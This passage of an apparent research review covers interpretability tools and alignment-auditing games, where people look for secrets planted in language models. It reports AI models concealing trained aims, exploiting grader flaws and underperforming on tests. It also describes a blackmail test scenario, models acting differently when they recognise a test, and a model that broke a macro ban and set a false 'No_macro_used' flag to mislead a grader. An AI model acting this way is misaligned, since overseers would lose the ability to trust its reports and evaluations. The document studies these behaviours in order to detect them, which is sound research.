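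An intervention can test the second part. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced its answer, Austin, through an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which suggests that the feature plays a role in choosing the capital.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene, for example by changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that favoured even numbers. The October paper accepts that the edited state affected the model's choice but doubts that this shows a belief about rewards, because the edit might have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt. It also points out that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow for hidden goals and strategic deception, because no independent record of them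 exists.

The criticism of the reconstruction score is correct, and the audit of specific claims supports it. But it applies less to a description that leads to a successful prediction about something else, such as the mismatched training examples behind the replies in Russian. In the secret-word results, naming "moon" identifies something in the activation, but further tests would be needed to show that the model uses it to choose hints or is deliberately concealing it.

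### Whether a model reads itself best

Developers usually build a verbalizer from a copy of the target model. Barez and colleagues note that this tends to work better than starting from another model. They count this as indirect evidence for privileged access, the idea that a model has information about its own internal states that outside observers lack.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to describe activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by having a program use it to predict how strongly the activation's direction would respond to various texts, then comparing the predictions with the real responses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own activations, compared with 21.1 for Qwen3-8B and 12.6 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. However, the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3,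 and the 70B model rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a connector to match its activations to the smaller model's. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that a model has an advantage because it already works with vectors in that form, and that this advantage is not evidence of introspection.

A second test in the same study is harder to explain this way because it involved no activations. The models had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Qwen may have done better because it could work out its own answer, while Llama had to guess what Qwen would say.

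Other tests of self-knowledge have given conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger models. The CHIVE tests by Karvonen and colleagues, described earlier, found no such advantage. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

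A copy of the target model is still the best starting point for a verbalizer. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged only 0.08 on the six fact-extraction tasks. But a copy also shares nearly all the target model's knowledge, so its guesses will often match what the target model knows, which makes its correct answers the hardest to attribute to the activation.

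### A checklist

1. **Text-only baseline.** Give the prompt and the question to an ordinary language model with no activations. The test fails if this model does as well as the verbalizer, because the task can't then show that the verbalizer found anything beyond the text.
2. **Swapped activation.** Keep the question the same and insert an activation from an unrelated text, then one from a different model that read the same text. In a failure, the answer stays the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of this check in which the list of candidates stays fixed and their ranking should change with the activation.
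3. **Knowledge mismatch.** Fine-tune the target model on facts that the verbalizer hasn't learned, using familiar words as answers. A verbalizer fails if it gives the answer it would have guessed anyway, or if it is just as accurate on a model that never learned the facts.
4. **Forced choice.** Compare the probabilities of several candidates, including plausible wrong ones. Failure means that the same candidate wins for every activation, or that the right one ranks no higher than the decoys.
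5. **Repeated samples.** Collect 10 to 20 answers, and describe neighbouring tokens as well. Scattered answers are a bad sign, as is a detail that appears only once. Agreement counts for little if the verbalizer has failed the second or third check.
6. **Independent confirmation.** Use the description to predict something that doesn't depend on the verbalizer, such as the effect of editing the prompt, the result of an intervention or the contents of the training data. The description fails if the prediction turns out to be wrong. If nobody can derive a prediction from it, it remains an untested hypothesis.

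## Choosing tests for an audit, and how much a clean result shows

Auditors often want to know whether a model has knowledge or an aim that it doesn't state. For an ordinary model, there is no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers therefore train a model to hide something and see whether auditors who don't know the secret can find it. In these auditing games, the auditors may be people or language models, and the score is how often they succeed.

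### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first family, Taboo, consists of secret-word models like those described earlier. Models in the second family follow an instruction hidden in their prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into unreadable letters and digits. Models in the third family act on knowledge of the user's gender. When asked how much iron the user needs each day, one version recommends 18 mg, the usual figure for women aged 19 to 50, and another recommends 8 mg.

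The auditor was a small language model that guessed the secret from one prompt and one reply, sometimes with the output of an extra tool. The audited model's replies to ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint, revealed something about the secret, but it usually refused direct demands for it.

Some of the tools read activations, including the logit lens and a tool that listed the tokens whose vectors were most similar to the activation. Another used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. The most successful input-output method had the model write the user's side of the conversation. After the assistant declined to reveal the secret but invited a guess, the user's next message began "Yes, it's:" and the model had to finish it.

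| | Taboo word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, reply only | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| Ordinary prompts, best activation reader | 85% | 49 | 85% |
| Direct prompts, reply only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Direct prompts, best activation reader | 4% | 52 | 87% |
| Direct prompts, unfinished user message | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The middle column gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time.

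Activation readers helped a lot on ordinary prompts, and the same tools gave little or no help when applied to the original models. However, the table shows the best reader for each column, chosen after the results were known. Feature descriptions were best for gender, but on ordinary prompts they lowered the score for the hidden instruction from 24 to 20. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect can't pick the best reader in advance.

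On direct prompts, the unfinished user message worked better than every activation reader. The models had learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but this seems not to have carried over to writing as the user. Taboo was the exception, partly because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, and asking for the word in another language worked better.

The Taboo results also show when to read activations. A model needs its secret word to give a hint but not to refuse a direct demand, so the word may be absent from its activations when it refuses. Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on direct prompts, scoring 59 on the hidden instruction and, as mentioned earlier, 21% on Taboo. Both scores are higher than those of the older activation readers, but the 59 is still far below the 97 scored with the unfinished message.

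### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. This kind of exercise is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the hidden aim can't be tested on it again.

Language models can repeat the auditing game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to success.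 The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Outside auditors may not have the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents descriptions of the model's activations, produced by a natural language autoencoder (NLA). These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data, so this is one of the stronger results in favour of reading activations.

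### Fifty-six models to audit

Ranking audit methods requires testing them on more than one secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess. The gentler version used example replies that revealed nothing, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. The combinations make 56 models.

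An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Unfinished user messages, many prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
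| Opening words of the model's reply, many prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, but they helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results together. Without this help, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might need less help.

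The leading tool's success depended largely on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Prompting with raw text, with the second model's help, exposed 87% of behaviours in document-trained models given the gentler anti-confession training, and 83% in those given the stricter kind. Asking a model to continue a document is a natural way to recover documents it has learned. On conversation-trained models given the stricter training, average success was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

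The effect of tools that read or alter activations also depended on the model being audited. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stricter training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points, in part because noisy outputs can distract the agent from useful questions.

Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. On the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two of the input-output tools. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. None of the activation readers helped the agent discover this, but unfinished user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model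 completed them as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The activation readers had processed 50 generic prompts, which may not have brought out a behaviour tied to one kind of user.

Each run allowed ten guesses, so an agent could make nine wrong ones and still succeed. A real auditor would also have to know which guess was right.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

All these games use secrets deliberately trained into a model. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation readers on naturally occurring behaviours, using the measured prompt edits from CHIVE described earlier. They gave a language model a conversation and had it estimate the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, the model could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

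The targets were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. For both targets, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The researchers repeated the Gemma test with predictors from two other model families. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
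| With NLA descriptions | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Allowing more calls or token positions didn't help either, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but almost never connected them. Of 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour, only 3 (0.6%) had a description that explicitly stated the cause. Describing every token, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%.

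The descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video service, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%. In fact, the change eliminated the behaviour. Overall, NLA descriptions made Opus more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

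### Why the tools did well in one setting and not the other

Narrow fine-tuning can leave strong traces. If a model has been fine-tuned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. However, natural behaviours are often caused by something in the prompt, so the relevant concept doesn't stand out.

Two other results support this explanation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the most useful positions for identifying what fine-tuning had taught a model come before the user's message. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the trace can't depend on the conversation. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without unrelated chat, and activation readers looked unrealistically effective. The published version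 mixed in ordinary chat to prevent this.

A second possibility is that activations contain little information about what would happen if the prompt were different. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this because their NLAs stopped improving at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, even with more layers and more training. But the information could be present in a form that doesn't show up in the output of current tools. Karvonen and colleagues leave both explanations open, and add that the predictors may have needed better instructions. The unsuccessful night of optimisation is some evidence against that last explanation.

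The test has limits. It excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's input or activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to forecast. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict. The filters also kept behaviours with concrete causes that a prompt edit could demonstrate, so an auditor could just try the edit. The tools might be more useful where no edit can show the cause, although their failure on easier cases is a reason for caution.

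Activation readers can still reveal natural knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text. The activations may therefore have contained information that Qwen didn't report well, though the verbalizer could also have inferred some of it. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so the descriptions are more useful for learning what Qwen represents than for learning about the writers.

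### An order for the tests

These results suggest starting with cheap tests and using expensive ones to fill the gaps:

1. Ask a capable language model to list possible causes or hidden aims before reading any activations. Given only a description of the Russian replies discussed earlier, Opus 4.5 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 in all 10.
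2. Test the model in ordinary chat, then with raw text, unfinished user messages and chosen opening words. Have another model write many varied prompts.
3. Search the training data, if it is available, for anything that would teach the suspected behaviour.
4. Read activations while the model is doing something that would require the secret, and compare them with those of an earlier version of the model if possible.
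5. Turn each lead into a prediction and test it with a prompt edit or an intervention. Leads from a verbalizer also need the controls for text inversion and guessing.
6. Run the whole procedure on models with planted secrets and on an unmodified model, without telling the auditors which is which. This measures both missed secrets and false accusations.

Using several methods is usually better than repeating one, because a single method can keep missing the same behaviour. In *AuditBench*, ordinary chat revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Summaries from Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model, revealed the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

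### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The method finds 58% of such behaviours, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never gives a false alarm. A clean result lowers the 10% to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

If the method finds 22%, as on the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 8%. A clean result from a weak method therefore lowers the chance very little. An auditor also rarely knows which kind of planted secret a real secret would resemble.

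Sometimes the question is narrower, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions. Let p be the rate of failure. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. A single failure changes the 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of about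 0.16%.

The trials must be independent. If an auditor samples 30 replies to each of 100 prompts, but each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the 3,000 replies count as only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

The rule also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Clean results on thousands of English coding questions give no bound for medical questions in Hindi. Even if the sample is realistic, a model can contain triggers that no feasible number of queries would find.

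### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell tests from real use breaks the condition about inputs, even if the topics and wording look representative to people. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99% of test conversations and mistakes 1% of real ones for tests. Its failure rate in the test is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, so there is a 55% chance that 3,000 trials will show no failures. The auditor would then report a rate below 0.1%, which is correct for the test conversations, but the rate in real use is about 2%.

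Models show signs of recognising tests without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

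Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the NLA measure changed when it should. Besides the comparisons with ordinary conversations and more realistic prompts described earlier, they steered the model's activations to change how strongly it represented being tested. The measure moved as predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model rarely mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were about designing evaluations. These checks are good evidence that the measure tracks something about testing, but an activation can represent the idea of a test without affecting what the model does.

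To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an auditor can compare failure rates on more and less realistic versions of the same task. If failures become more common as the signs of recognition fade, the original clean result is a poor guide to real use. Dropping the flagged transcripts is less reliable. If 26% of 3,000 clean transcripts are flagged, the remaining 2,220 give an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, but this assumes the flags caught every recognised test and the rest resemble real conversations. Reusing prompts from actual conversations, with users' permission, is safer, though simulated files and tools may still reveal that it is a test.

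### Whether auditors need more than black-box access

In 2025, according to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors generally had only black-box access to unreleased models. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. Barez and colleagues hold that measures based on behaviour, such as having testers try to provoke bad responses, can fail when a model pretends to be well behaved. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

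In the other games, however, input-output methods won most of the direct comparisons, and CHIVE found no benefit from activation readers. But the winning methods require more control than a chat window provides. An auditor must be able to submit raw text, write the start of the model's reply or leave the user's message unfinished. Cywiński and colleagues count all three as black-box access, though they note that services don't normally let users leave a message unfinished. An agreement that promises auditors "black-box access" could therefore rule out the best black-box tests.

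The stronger argument for deeper access is that outputs may not answer some questions, such as why a model acted as it did. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned one. An auditor with only the text could have caught the false variable by reading the script, but would have had to guess why the model set it.
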